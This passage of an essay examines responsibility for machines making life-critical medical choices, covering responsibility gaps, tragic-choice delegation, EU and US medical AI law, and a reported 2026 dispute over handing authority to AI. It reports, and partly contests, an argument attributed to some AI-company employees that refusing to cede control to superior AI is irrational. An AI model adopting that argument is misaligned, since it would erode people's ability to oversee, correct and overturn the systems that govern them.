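The usual reply to Matthias about learning machines is that people still answer for the decision to use them. The owner of a dangerous dog can't predict whom it will bite, but she knows it might bite someone. Similarly, a hospital that connects unpredictable software to a pump takes a risk with its patients and can be negligent in doing so. This reply works when the risk was unreasonable, but less well when everyone was careful and the machine still did something nobody could have expected. Then perhaps no one deserves blame, though that also happens when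 a patient dies in a well-performed operation.

Responsibility is hard to assign partly because "responsible" has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* separates who should be punished or pay compensation from what duties each person had in building and using the computer. A company can owe compensation without being at fault, and someone can owe an explanation even when nobody is at fault. If the pump's choice to treat patient A is morally justified, nobody is to blame for B's death, but his family can still ask why he didn't get the dose. Saying that the machine chose doesn't answer them, so someone has to be able to explain and defend the rule it followed.

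In practice, people may hold the wrong person responsible rather than no one. In 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Its software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly predicted her path. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the safety driver, who had been looking away from the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. Giving someone a veto they can't realistically use may therefore do more to protect the manufacturer than the patient.

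### Letting a machine make a tragic choice

The philosopher John Danaher argued in 2022 that a responsibility gap is sometimes welcome. In a tragic choice, even the best option does a serious wrong or leaves someone with a legitimate complaint. People who make such choices may feel guilty for years. They can pretend that the choice was easy, accept the burden, or pass it to somebody else, who then suffers in their place. A machine doesn't suffer, so Danaher thinks that delegating some tragic choices to machines would spare people this harm.

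A nurse who has one dose and two dying patients might well be grateful to let a pump decide who gets it. Hüholt and Szech's participants seemed to want the same relief when they left a hard choice to an AI. But somebody still has to decide what rule the pump follows, so delegation moves the burden from the nurse to a committee. That is probably an improvement, because the committee has time to think and no patient in front of it.

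Sparing the committee the burden too has a drawback, because guilt, though unpleasant, makes people ask whether they chose badly. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* warns that software can act as a "moral buffer", which lets people distance themselves from what they do with it. The five-year limit in the UK's liver formula disadvantaged young patients for years before most people knew about it, and a surgeon who had to turn down each of those patients in person might have complained sooner. Danaher's argument is therefore strongest when bedside staff are spared the choice and a named group has to review the results.

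### What the law requires of medical AI

The European Union and the United States both regulate medical machines before they reach patients, but neither has a general rule that a clinician must approve each decision a machine makes.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation applies the strictest checks to class III devices, which include those that diagnose a patient and use the diagnosis to treat her. It lists closed-loop systems and automated external defibrillators as examples. An independent body must examine the design and clinical evidence before the manufacturer can sell such a device.

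The EU's AI Act will add duties for high-risk AI, which includes most AI in medical devices that need this kind of independent assessment. People must be able to oversee the system, understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, override it and stop it. Oversight must be in proportion to the risk and the system's autonomy, so a pump that acts in seconds could still comply. These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were originally due to apply in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028. A month later, it also proposed exempting medical devices from most of the Act's direct requirements.

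An older restriction in EU data protection law gives people the right not to be subject to a decision with serious effects that a computer makes entirely by itself. Where the decision uses health data, the main exceptions are explicit consent and a law that serves a substantial public interest. A defibrillator's wearer can consent before the operation, but the unconscious woman beside the pump can't. On a strict reading, which legislators probably didn't intend, a hospital would therefore need a specific law to let the pump save her.

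In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if it treats patients. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that only advises clinicians, provided that they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption doesn't cover machines that act alone. The riskiest devices, including implanted defibrillators, need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to show that they are safe and effective. The FDA does allow machines to work without a clinician. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes and gives a result that no specialist has to interpret.

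The two systems differ more in what happens after an injury. A new EU directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for defective software even if they were not careless. Courts can presume a defect when the technology is too complex for the patient to prove one. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that premarket approval blocks most state lawsuits over a device's design. An American harmed by an approved device may therefore have nobody to sue, even though its engineers could explain what went wrong. Judges and legislators created this gap and could close it.

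### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies have recently argued about the same question in public. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Axios, 25 November) that some employees of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, think humanity will and often should hand authority to superintelligent AI. They say that once AI is clearly better than any person at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to hand over control is irrational or even unethical. They compare this with driverless cars that are safer than human drivers.

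Mills also quoted a February interview in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that where lives or safety are at stake, people will "really want to turn it over" to AI, though society will need time to adapt. Rival executives objected to the general idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang of Meta rejected a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said that people should keep control of the future.

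Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will, according to Castro (2026) in Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He said Axios had confused AI governing society with AI completing a particular task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He opposes the first even if it would be more efficient, but thinks the second could save many lives. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times, in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026), noted that Amodei's reply did not address his earlier remarks.

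The distinction makes those remarks easier to reconcile with his denial. Pulling an F-16 out of a dive is a life-critical task, but the software that does it doesn't govern anyone. Mills also reports that Amodei said people will want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions. That view is closer to Kuflik's than to that of the employees who argue from competence alone.

But some tasks are also a way of governing. Software that ranks patients for a liver performs a single task, but across a whole country it determines who lives. In such cases, it matters who chose the rule and whether anyone can still change it. A hospital delegates a task when it lets the pump apply a triage rule that staff and patients have agreed on and review every year. If the software also chooses the rule and nobody can overturn it, the software is governing the patients, even in a hospital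 with one pump.
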